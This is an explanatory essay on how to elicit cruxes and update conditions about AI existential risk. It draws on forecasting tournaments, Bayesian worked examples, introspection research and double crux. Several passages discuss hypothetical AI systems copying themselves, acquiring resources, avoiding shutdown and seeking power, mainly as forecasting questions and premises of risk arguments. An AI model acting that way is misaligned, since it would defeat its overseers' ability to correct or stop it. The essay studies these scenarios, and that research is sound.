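# Asking AI safety stakeholders what evidence would change their minds

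## What is a crux, and what is an update condition?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about how dangerous it is, and long discussion has done little to change that. One way to study the disagreement is to ask each person, in advance and in a fixed form, which findings would change their view and by how much. The people worth asking include researchers, company staff, officials, forecasters, campaigners and members of the public whom AI will affect. A *stakeholder* is anyone with a part in decisions about AI risk.

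Much of the recent work starts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, ran between June and October 2022. By Williams's count, it had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, and the experts worked on particular threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce a shared set of good estimates.

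Participants refined their forecasts and written rationales in teams over four stages, and the organisers gave prizes for good rationales. Paying for accuracy was harder, because some questions would not be settled until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback is slow and good early proxies are hard to find. For dates after 2030 the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which each person also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters and was scored on how accurate those predictions were. This rewards skill at predicting other forecasters, which may not reflect skill at predicting the future. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, notes that superforecasters scored better mainly because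 they were better at predicting one another.

The median forecasts for AI were these, with the number of forecasters in brackets:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 humans left | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
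| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two median forecasts for extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of about eight, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one doubted that slow written threads could convey such complicated arguments, and another described waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. A reader there pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been an unusual group. The 3% median also comes from only 29 people.

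Track records have not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. If neither debate nor past accuracy shows which side is right, it makes sense to ask both sides what evidence would change their minds.

### The basic terms

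The *ultimate question*, U, is the one people finally disagree about. Here it is whether AI will cause a catastrophe of some defined kind by 2100. A *crux*, C, is a narrower question whose answer would change a person's view of U, ideally one that will be answered soon. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up to the tournament that brought AI sceptics and worried experts together in 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for cruxes that would mostly be answered by 2030.

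A *conditional forecast* is a probability for one event, assuming that another has happened. P(U|C) means the probability of U given C. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to assume that a candidate crux had come out positive by 2030, and then give their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

The tournament's organisers had tried something similar in a survey afterwards. They asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour across the board, had arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, and the gap in percentage points had grown. The comparison is rough because the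 two questions defined extinction slightly differently. Still, the groups disagree about more than when AGI will arrive.

In a conditional forecast, C may cause U or only be evidence about it. Worried experts in the follow-up said that a war between major powers would change their estimate of AI risk, perhaps because governments at war would rush to build more powerful systems. A laboratory test that finds a dangerous ability only reveals what was already there. Someone who wants to reduce the risk should care which kind of crux they are dealing with, because preventing a war might reduce it but preventing a test would not.

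An *update condition* is an advance statement of which observation would change a belief, in which direction and by how much. "I would worry more if AI got much better" is too vague to count. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, gave a proper example in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). If an independent evaluator concluded by 2030 that the best AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, the sceptics' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

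### Bayes' rule, with 100 futures

How much a finding should change someone's belief in a claim depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the person's old belief to give a new one.

A hypothetical person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, she expects a catastrophe in 20. Her crux is whether evaluators will report a certain dangerous ability by 2030. She expects that report in 10 of the 20 futures with a catastrophe and in 10 of the 80 without one.

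If the report comes, she can cross out every future without it. That leaves 20 futures, 10 of which end in catastrophe, so her belief rises to 50%. If 2030 passes with no report, she is left with the other 80 futures. Ten of those end in catastrophe, so her belief falls to 12.5%.

The same calculation in symbols is

P(U|C) = P(C|U) × P(U) ÷ P(C) = 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5.

The report has a probability of one half in the bad futures and one eighth in the good ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Her odds before the report were 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4 gives 1 to 1, which is again 50%.

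Now weight each possible new belief by the chance that she ends up holding it. The report has a 20% chance and would take her to 50%; its absence has an 80% chance and would take her to 12.5%. The average is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 20%, exactly where she started. In general,

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C).

This has to hold because the answer to the crux only sorts her futures into two piles, and the total number of bad ones is still 20. Someone who expects to believe 30% on average after the answer comes in already has reasons to believe 30% and should say so today. The rule fixes only the average, so she can be quite sure that her belief will move, as long as she doesn't expect it to rise or fall on average.

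So both answers to a crux must change the estimate. People often say that some discovery would alarm them but forget to say that its absence should reassure them. In the example, there is a 20% chance of the report, which would raise the estimate by 30 points, and an 80% chance of no report, which would lower it by 7.5 points. Multiplying each change by its probability gives 6 points in both cases, and the expected rise always equals the expected fall.

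Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which a positive answer is good news. A worried participant starts at 25% and considers a crux with a 20% chance of a positive answer. A positive answer would lower his estimate to 6.2% and a negative one would raise it to 29.7%, and the weighted average is 25%. They also describe a sceptic at 1% who, on a question with the same 20% chance, would move to 3.37% if the answer were positive and 0.41% if it were negative.

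The rule also shows what a forecaster's answers imply about other questions. If a superforecaster's extinction forecasts match both medians from the AGI survey, 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, that person cannot consistently give AGI by 2070 more than a 22.5% chance. Otherwise, the extinction risk from the AGI scenarios alone would exceed 0.225%. This is a useful check on an individual's forecasts, but group medians need not pass it, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people.

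Real people may fail the check. Karger and colleagues remark that the lack of movement in the tournament would be puzzling if its participants had been methodical Bayesians. Even a careful reasoner will have learned much besides the answer to C by 2030, so her belief that year may match neither of her two conditional forecasts.

### Popper's version

The demand that people say in advance what would change their minds predates this work on AI. In the 1930s, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if it rules out some possible observations. He later added that its defenders should settle beforehand which observations would refute it. He admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted that the sun would bend starlight by a specific amount, and observations of the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it.

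Forecasts of AI risk rarely allow such a clean test. A person who gives extinction a 3% chance has ruled out neither extinction nor survival. An update condition therefore requires only a shift of a stated size, which is less than Popper required. The averaging rule still preserves part of his requirement, because if no finding could make a person less worried about AI, no finding could make that person more worried without inconsistency.

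### Three things people call a crux

Much confusion in arguments about AI comes from using "crux" for different things. One is the *red flag*, an event that would greatly change a view if it happened, however unlikely it is. The evaluator's finding about self-copying AI was a red flag for the sceptics. It would have multiplied their estimate by ten, but Karger says they gave it only about a 1% chance. By the averaging rule, its absence would lower their estimate only slightly, from 0.1% to about 0.09%.

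The sceptics may not have noticed that, by Bayes' rule, those figures also imply a 10% chance (1% × 1% ÷ 0.1%) of such a finding by 2030, given that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. On these rounded numbers, even if a catastrophe is coming, there is a 90% chance of no such warning by 2030. That explains why the absence of a warning would reassure them so little.

Rosenberg and colleagues reserve "crux" for a question that matters in expectation, taking into account both its probability and its effect. The invented report above is a crux because it has a fair chance of appearing and beliefs would shift considerably whether or not it does. The same event can be a red flag to one person and a crux in expectation to another. The worried experts ranked the evaluator's finding among their strongest cruxes, but it scored low for the sceptics because they thought it very unlikely.

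Then there is the premise without which an argument fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a well-known case for AI risk by 2070 as a chain of such premises, and Hadshar lists his probabilities for the first four, each of which assumes the ones before it:

- it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to seek power (65%)
- there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%)
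- systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%)
- some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do very great damage, say over a trillion dollars (65%)

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 14%. The product would fall to zero if the third premise were false and rise to about 34% if it were certain, so on paper the premise is a major crux. But no announcement will settle whether safe systems are "much harder" to build, so the premise cannot serve as an update condition until someone finds an observable sign of it. Rejecting a premise also undermines only the argument that depends on it. A person who rejects Carlsmith's third premise may still fear that people will misuse AI deliberately.

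### What different stakeholders want from the exercise

Someone choosing research projects should mostly look for cruxes in expectation. A study that will very likely confirm what everyone already expects will seldom change anyone's plans, however dramatic a different result would be. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters with this in mind and produced 75 forecasting questions.

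Officials have more use for red flags. A policy trigger is a rule, set in advance, that a certain event will lead to a certain response, and it can be worth having even for an event with a 1% chance. The rule takes little effort to maintain until the event happens, and it then spares officials an argument in the middle of an emergency. Officials also need to know how large people think the risk is. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policy debates about AI tend to assume the risk is big enough to matter, but hardly anyone states a starting figure. He contrasted this with inflation, for which economists have collected regular forecasts since the 1960s. He also conceded that a number from an anonymous crowd is hard to act on by itself, and that decision-makers want to know the mechanism behind it. A good crux describes part of that mechanism.

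Others want to understand their opponents. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree agree beforehand on what evidence would count for each side, and each has to describe the other's view fairly. Double crux is a conversational technique with a similar aim for two people. Either method can succeed without changing anyone's mind, for example by showing that two people who seemed to disagree about AI's abilities actually disagreed about how governments would respond.

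A change in belief may also leave a decision unchanged. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various threats to humanity. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a sceptic in the follow-up study who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high". A finding that moved this person from one figure to the other would be a very large crux for the forecast but would not change their view of the policy.

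## How should a question about mind-changing evidence be worded?

An update condition is a prediction about oneself. Someone who says a finding would raise her estimate from 20% to 50% assumes she knows what her present estimate depends on. Psychologists have doubted for decades that people know this about their own beliefs, and that doubt affects how to word the question.

### Do people know what their beliefs rest on?

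*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews earlier experiments on this point and adds several new ones. In one of the new experiments, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

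In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which hinted at the answer to a later question. For example, students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such hints, the share of students who gave the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although they could still remember the pairs. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

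People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had made the scene more moving. The researchers then showed the passage to students who had read the shorter version and asked what difference it would have made. They predicted almost the same effect that the other students had reported. A person asked what evidence would change her mind has to make a similar guess about something she has not yet seen.

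Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked whether something influenced their judgement work out whether it would plausibly have that effect, rather than looking back at how they reached the judgement. This is why readers and non-readers of the passage gave the same answer. On this theory, people are often right when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. That is mildly encouraging for questions about AI, because a report that AI models can evade shutdown is an obvious reason to worry. People are more likely to overlook influences such as the opinions of those around them. In experiments by Latané and Darley that Nisbett and Wilson review, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, but insisted that the others had not influenced them.

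Later experiments on "choice blindness" tricked people into defending choices they had not made. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with colleagues, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained their supposed choice without difficulty. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and a colleague did the same with a survey of moral opinions, secretly reversing two of the answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and they often argued well for the opposite of what they had just said.

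These experiments have limits. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They concede that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that the reasons people gave may have been real causes too. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that readers who take the stocking experiment as proof that introspection is untrustworthy are wrong about what the shoppers could have introspected. Stockings and photographs also matter much less to people than AI risk does to a researcher who has studied it for years. The experiments show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that an update condition is right, but they don't show that stakeholders' update conditions are wrong.

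A wrong answer can also be honest. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn write that people often try to block out unwanted thoughts, though researchers dispute whether they succeed. Wilson and Dunn think a more common problem is that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness.

### Asking for a change or asking for two beliefs

Pollsters often ask people directly how an event has changed their views. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct with underage women made them more or less likely to support the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Twenty-nine per cent said "more likely". In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) think that those voters were reporting their level of support for Moore rather than a change in it. Psychologists call it *response substitution* when people use a question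 about one thing to express an opinion about another.

Graham and Coppock propose a *counterfactual format* instead. The interviewer asks a person for her opinion given the information, then for the opinion she would have held without it. The researcher subtracts the second answer from the first to estimate how much the information changed her opinion.

To compare the formats, they needed to know the real effect of the information, so they ran randomised experiments. In one, people read about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator in Minnesota. A randomly chosen group also read that a fellow legislator had accused him of sexual harassment. The difference in support between the groups gives an unbiased estimate of the accusation's effect on support for him.

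| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to the direct question | 87% "less likely" to support him | 57% "no change" |
| Estimate from the counterfactual format (7-point scale) | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Effect in the randomised experiment (7-point scale) | +0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers to the direct question suggested that Cornish had lost Democrats, but he had actually lost Republicans. The counterfactual format correctly showed the larger loss among Republicans but underestimated it by about half. These groups were small, and the experimental effects have a standard error of about a third of a point, but the pattern held more widely. According to the article's later *Errata*, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the counterfactual format did so in 3 of 20. *Are Trump’s Indictments Rallying His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues,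 2023) compared the formats after Donald Trump's federal indictment over classified documents. The direct question again produced overwhelmingly partisan answers and implausibly large effects.

The order of questions matters too. When Graham and Coppock asked people for their current opinion first, the share who then reported any change fell by 10 percentage points. People who had already stated their opinion had less reason to use the next question to express it.

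Something similar could easily happen with AI. If an interviewer asks a sceptic whether the release of GPT-4 made her more or less worried, she may say "less" because she thinks the fuss was overblown, even if her estimate of the risk never changed. It is better to ask for her current estimate, and then what it would be if GPT-4 had never been released. Her second answer is still a guess. Graham and Coppock treat such answers as people's *beliefs* about what influenced them, and it is sensible to treat update conditions the same way.

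### The open question and the structured item

"What would change your mind about AI?" is a good opening question. People can raise things the researcher has never thought of and explain how one event would lead to another. But they rarely say how likely the evidence is, how much it would change their view, or what they would think if it never appeared. Someone who asks for proof that AI will always obey us may have named something nobody could produce. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people may also simply list things that would be good reasons for anyone to change their mind.

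A structured item asks for four numbers:

1. What is the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?
2. What is the probability that a certain finding will appear by the end of 2030?
3. If it does appear, what will your answer to question 1 be?
4. If it does not, what will your answer to question 1 be?

In their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked people for their estimate of the risk, the chance of a particular event, and their estimate of the risk if that event happened. They then calculated the estimate if it didn't happen. They illustrate the method with a hypothetical Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. That possibility contributes 0.35 × 28 = 9.8 percentage points of her 20% estimate. The remaining 10.2 points must come from the 65% chance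 that it doesn't happen, so her estimate in that case must be 10.2 ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%.

The calculation saves time, but it assumes that Alice is consistent. If someone had asked her, she might have said that she would stay at 20% if the behaviour never appeared. Her answers would then contradict each other, and the researcher could ask her to reconsider. With only three answers, the researcher infers that her estimate would fall, which may be wrong. Three answers can still reveal some inconsistencies. A person who puts the risk at 10%, gives the evidence a 50% chance of appearing, and says it would take her to 30% is inconsistent, because that half of the possibilities alone contributes 15 percentage points to a total she put at 10.

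A structured question also reveals little about people's reasons. In the 2023 study, participants spent no more than about ten minutes on each of 33 quick questions and wrote only brief explanations. The answers to six of those questions would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group, and the researchers could only partly explain why. They also did not ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, although changing a settled view may require that.

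The two formats therefore work best in sequence. In the study, participants and staff first came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, mostly through open discussion. The researchers turned the most promising ones into the 33 quick questions. They also asked four longer questions that took about an hour each.

### From a vague worry to the METR question

"I would worry if AI could escape shutdown" commits the speaker to almost nothing as an update condition. "Escape shutdown" could describe any program that ignores a command to close. "Could" might refer to a laboratory test or a thought experiment, and "worry" could mean anything from slight unease to believing there is a 50% chance of extinction. The statement also has no deadline, so the speaker can always say that the condition hasn't been met yet.

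Rosenberg and colleagues used a much tighter version. They asked whether ARC Evals, or a project with similar aims, would conclude by 31 December 2030 that the most advanced AI models could do all of the following:

- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help
- acquire resources effectively
- avoid deactivation while operating "in the wild"

ARC Evals, now called METR, tests whether the most advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe. A model running on a single machine is fairly easy to switch off. A model that could copy itself to other machines would be harder to switch off, but it would also need money or some other way to get those machines.

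Participants gave their probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rather than their level of "worry". The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, meaning that annual world output stays below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars), or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is precise, but nobody will be able to confirm that a collapse lasted a million years. A crux needs a more practical test, such as one based on what METR has published, which anyone can check in January 2031.

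The choice of judge is still a problem. The question is about what evaluators will *conclude*, so "no" could mean either that they tested the models thoroughly and found nothing, or that companies refused to let them test at all. The wording alone also doesn't settle whether a company's own safety team is a project "with similar aims", or what happens if two evaluators disagree.

The difference between finding nothing and not looking can be large. Suppose a person at 20% sees a 20% chance that evaluators will report the abilities, a 50% chance that they will test properly and find nothing, and a 30% chance that nobody will manage a proper test. A positive report would move her to 35%, and clean tests would move her to 12%. By the averaging rule, she must be at about 23% if nobody tests properly. A researcher who offers her only "yes" and "no" will record about 16% for "no", which she would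 not believe in either case. Offering "not tested" as a separate outcome would be better.

Participants and readers had other complaints, mostly about what counts as avoiding deactivation. One worried participant said the forecast "varies massively" depending on the definition. Under the detailed rules, models must successfully resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment, but one reader of the published study was still unsure what this meant. The reader didn't know whether a model could just rent space from several cloud companies, so that new copies start up whenever someone deletes one, or would have to break into secured private computing clusters and spread there. The reader thought the second task would be far harder, because leading models need specialised hardware, and that humans would need a team of engineers to do it.

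A sceptic whom the researchers call James had a longer list of objections:

- models might have the abilities only barely
- having the abilities in the wild is different from being in the wild
- nothing in the question requires the AI to harm anyone
- the AI need not be able to improve itself
- a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards

Only the objection about "barely" clearly points to a fault in the wording. The others are reasons the finding would not alarm James much, and a good question should bring out such reasons.

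A stricter question could require a published test in which one model keeps a copy of itself running for a week, on money it obtained itself, while a skilled team tries to shut it down. This wording would answer James's point about "barely" and most of the reader's question. Evaluators would probably have to use a realistic simulation, since a responsible team would not release such a model. Stricter wording also makes a "yes" less likely. If the standard is too high, the event would be a red flag, but nobody would be reassured if it didn't happen.

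A question can also set too low a standard for evidence. Both groups in the study thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and resist being switched off (*instrumental convergence*). But the median person in each group would not have changed their view at all if researchers had published at least four peer-reviewed examples by 2030. One worried participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and a sceptic had already reviewed a paper claiming to have one. The sceptics cared more about whether developers would try to disable a system for seeking power after spending at least $10 million to build it. A company would be unlikely to give up such an expensive system without good reason, so this would be harder to dismiss than another paper.

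### What people imagine when they read "if"

For each crux, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for their probability of catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". People can read this in two ways. On an *all-else-equal* reading, they imagine the event happening in the world they expect and change only what the event would cause. On an *all-things-considered* reading, they also consider what kind of world would have produced the event.

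The researchers give the example of a law regulating AI. A person could support the law because it might make AI safer, but still become more worried on learning that the US government had passed it by 2030. Its passage could mean that AI had become alarming enough to force the government to act.

Confusing these readings can reverse the result. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 20% and the chance of such a law at 50%. All things considered, her estimate would rise to 26% if the law passed, because she would take that as a sign that AI is dangerous, and so it would fall to 14% if the law did not pass. But suppose she answers all else equal, and says 15% because she thinks the law would reduce the risk by a quarter. A researcher who calculates the missing number from that answer will get 25% and conclude that she would be more worried if the law did not pass, when she would actually be less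 worried.

Bayes' rule requires the all-things-considered reading, because the averaging rule holds only if people take into account everything they would learn from the event. Rosenberg and colleagues judged from participants' comments that most had read the question this way, so they avoided drawing many conclusions about which events participants thought good or bad in themselves. A few people may still have read it the other way, and their answers couldn't be identified from the numbers alone.

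The METR question shows how many considerations the wider reading includes. A positive finding would suggest that AI was progressing quickly, but also that evaluators were good at their jobs. For the second reason, one worried participant would have been slightly *less* worried after such a finding. Another expected it to improve the policy response but also to mean that dangerous AI would arrive sooner, and could not say which mattered more. A question can't remove these disagreements, but it can make clear that such considerations count. The instructions could be: "Imagine that it is January 2031 and you have just learned that this has happened. Take into account everything it suggests about the world." A researcher who wants to know whether a law would help should ask about that separately.

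Any question with a deadline also has the hidden condition that someone is still alive to answer it. When the researchers asked about a year of economic growth above 15% before 2070, one worried participant assumed that humanity had survived that year and lowered the forecast accordingly.

Even people who agree on how to read a question may picture different events. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen, who commented on the study, with the point that "Will an AI resist being shut down?" could mean very different things to different participants. A worried person may imagine an AI holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic may imagine something harmless that only technically meets the criteria.

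If a question counts both dramatic and trivial escapes as a "yes", that alone could produce a large disagreement. Suppose two people agree that the risk would be 30% after a dramatic escape and 2% after a trivial one. The worried one thinks that 80% of possible "yes" answers would be dramatic, so her conditional forecast is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 2 = 24.4%. The sceptic thinks that only 5% would be, which gives 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.4%. The 21-point gap comes entirely from their different views of which kind of escape is likely, since they agree on what each kind would mean for the risk. The researcher could find this out by asking each of them to describe the event in a sentence or two, or by asking about dramatic and trivial escapes separately.

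Events that mix good and bad news can also make an important subject look irrelevant. The researchers asked whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year between 2023 and 2030, and the median person in each group would not have changed their estimate. Some participants saw little connection with AI, and others pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. But one remarked that growth driven by AI could be good news, because useful AI must be fairly well controlled, or bad news, because it must be powerful. A person who believes both may report no change, although learning either one alone would change her estimate a lot.

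### Testing whether a crux is real

A person can give four clear numbers about a clear event and still be wrong about what would change her mind. A researcher can run some checks before accepting her answer, though the evidence that these checks work is uneven.

The easiest check is whether both outcomes would move the stakeholder's belief. If "yes" would raise it, the rules of probability require "no" to lower it, at least slightly. The researcher has to ask for both numbers, because a "no" number calculated from her other answers will always pass. Passing also shows only that her numbers are consistent, and someone good at arithmetic could make up consistent numbers for a finding she would ignore.

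The evidence must also be attainable, meaning that someone the respondent would believe could produce it before the deadline. One question in the 2023 study was whether a panel chosen by the worried participants would judge that the problem of making AI do what people intend had been solved in theory. A yes from the panel would not have changed the median sceptic's view at all. The researchers note that answers to such a question may mostly show how far people trust the panel. It would help to ask each respondent to name who could provide the evidence and whose word they would accept. This is a reasonable precaution, but no experiment here shows that it leads to better answers.

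Someone who names a crux should ideally have responded to similar evidence in the past, but her memory is not a good guide to whether she did. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students joined a group discussion in which a well-prepared confederate argued against their side. Most of those who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having originally opposed busing. Students who had not joined a discussion remembered their opinions accurately.

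Dated forecasts are therefore much better than recollections. The 2023 study recorded forecasts at the beginning and end of a two-month period, shortly after the release of GPT-4. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered theirs, and three of the six gave growing attention to AI or the prospect of regulation as the reason. One had gone from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted. The records show that these people changed their forecasts, but the reasons are self-reported. Even so, if one of them names regulation as a crux, that is more believable than the same claim from someone whose forecast did not change that spring. The test assumes, without showing, that past changes predict future ones.

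Finally, the answer should stay the same when the question is reworded. Graham and Coppock got different results just by asking for people's current opinion first, which is good evidence that wording can change answers. Answers also differed in the 2023 study, where participants considered the METR question twice, in a ten-minute version and an hour-long version with slightly different wording. The worried group's median probability of a positive finding was 40% in the short version and 25% in the long one.

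The answers to another pair of questions differed even more. The researchers asked about "escalating warning shots", in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. In the quick version, the worried group's median estimate of existential risk was 37% if this happened and about 23% if it did not. In the longer version, it was 17% if this happened and again about 23% if it did not. The effect may have reversed because people with more time thought about how the world would respond. But the group had only 11 people, and both the wording and the time allowed changed between versions, so it is impossible to tell which change made the difference. Judged by the participants' own later answers, a report based only on the quick version would have been wrong about whether warning shots raise or lower the estimated risk.

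## How do people who disagree look for cruxes together?

Checking her own cruxes won't tell a stakeholder whether the same findings would change the mind of someone who disagrees with her. If she expects a laboratory result to settle the matter but her opponent would dismiss it, they will still disagree after it arrives. Some methods have the two people look together beforehand for findings that matter to both.

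### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a conversation method called double crux. Duncan Sabien describes it in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook. Two people who disagree about a statement, A, look for another statement, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A.

People who are trying to win an argument have a reason to hide what their view depends on. Sabien describes someone burying the real crux in a list of eleven supporting points, so that the opponent wastes time attacking the other ten. Two people who both want the truth can save that time by telling each other where to aim. The steps are:

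1. Find a disagreement. It can be a matter of degree, as when one person thinks something 60% likely and the other 90%.
2. Make it specific by defining the terms and choosing concrete cases, preferably about what someone should do.
3. List cruxes separately, then compare the lists and look for one that both people share.
4. Imagine the shared crux turning out each way, and check for any reluctance to change one's view of A. Sabien calls this step "resonate".
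5. Repeat with a narrower statement until there is something to check.

The two people have succeeded if they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about A. In Sabien's example, both agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not otherwise. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but a researcher could study that.

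### A worked example

Suppose Nadia wants a law that forbids companies to release their most capable AI models until outside evaluators approve them, and Owen opposes it. They write down their reasons separately. Nadia thinks companies' own tests miss dangerous behaviour and that competition makes companies hurry. Owen thinks outside evaluators would find little that the companies had missed, and that waiting for approval would let foreign rivals catch up.

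"We disagree about whether the evaluators would find anything," Owen says. "If they did, I'd have to think again." Nadia admits that if the evaluators found nothing, the law would only waste time. To make this testable, the two imagine that over the next year evaluators examine ten models that companies are ready to release. Nadia expects serious faults in at least three of the models, and Owen in at most one.

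Nadia then asks Owen to imagine reading that the evaluators had found serious faults in four of the ten models. "I'd want every company to invite them in," he says, "but I still wouldn't want a law." He assumes that companies would fix the faults without being forced to, and Nadia doesn't. Their candidate was a crux for her but not for him, so they replace it. The new question is whether evaluators will find serious faults in at least three of the ten models *and* a company will release one of those models without fixing it. They agree that the law would be worth having if this happens, and not otherwise.

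Sabien's steps do not require numbers, but Nadia and Owen could add them:

| | Chance that this happens | Chance that the law would do more good than harm | ...if it happens | ...if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 70% | 80% | 95% | 45% |
| Owen | 20% | 25% | 65% | 15% |

Both sets of answers satisfy the averaging rule. Either outcome would put Nadia and Owen on the same side of 50% and shrink the gap between them from 55 points to 30. The remaining 30 points must come from another disagreement, perhaps about the foreign rivals, so they have a reason to look for another crux.

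### Does double crux work?

Nobody seems to know whether double crux works. Sabien reports "some preliminary success" but says that the method "has yet to receive formal study", and when CFAR presented it publicly in 2016, the instructors were still experimenting with how to do it. A commenter on the original *Double Crux* post suspected that the crux itself matters little, and that the method works mainly by giving people a goal other than winning. An experiment could test this by assigning some pairs to double crux and others to an equally long and friendly discussion with no mention of cruxes.

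The method also relies on people knowing what their beliefs depend on. Sabien says that each person has "a huge advantage at knowing the structure" of their own beliefs, but Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give some reason to doubt this. Step 4 may help, since it was how Owen discovered that what he had thought was a crux was not one.

One reader of Sabien's chapter described people who knew no medicine using double crux to discuss, in effect, whether a surgeon was cutting correctly. They searched for cruxes among their existing beliefs when they should have opened a textbook. Two people arguing about AI could likewise settle on a crux that researchers have already resolved. Another reader thought the method suits only people who work out their views for themselves. Someone who worries about AI because experts she trusts are worried may have no technical crux, only the question of whether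 those experts deserve her trust.

A belief can also rest on many weak reasons, with no single crux. Suppose a woman would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% without any particular evidence, but has six independent reasons to worry, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Together they multiply her odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, which takes her to 19%. If one of the six turned out to be worthless, she would still be at 13%, and losing three would leave her at about 6%. If her discussion partner presses her for a crux, she may name her most vivid reason and then hardly move when it fails, which would look like bad faith. A better question is what she would believe if four of the six failed (about 4%).

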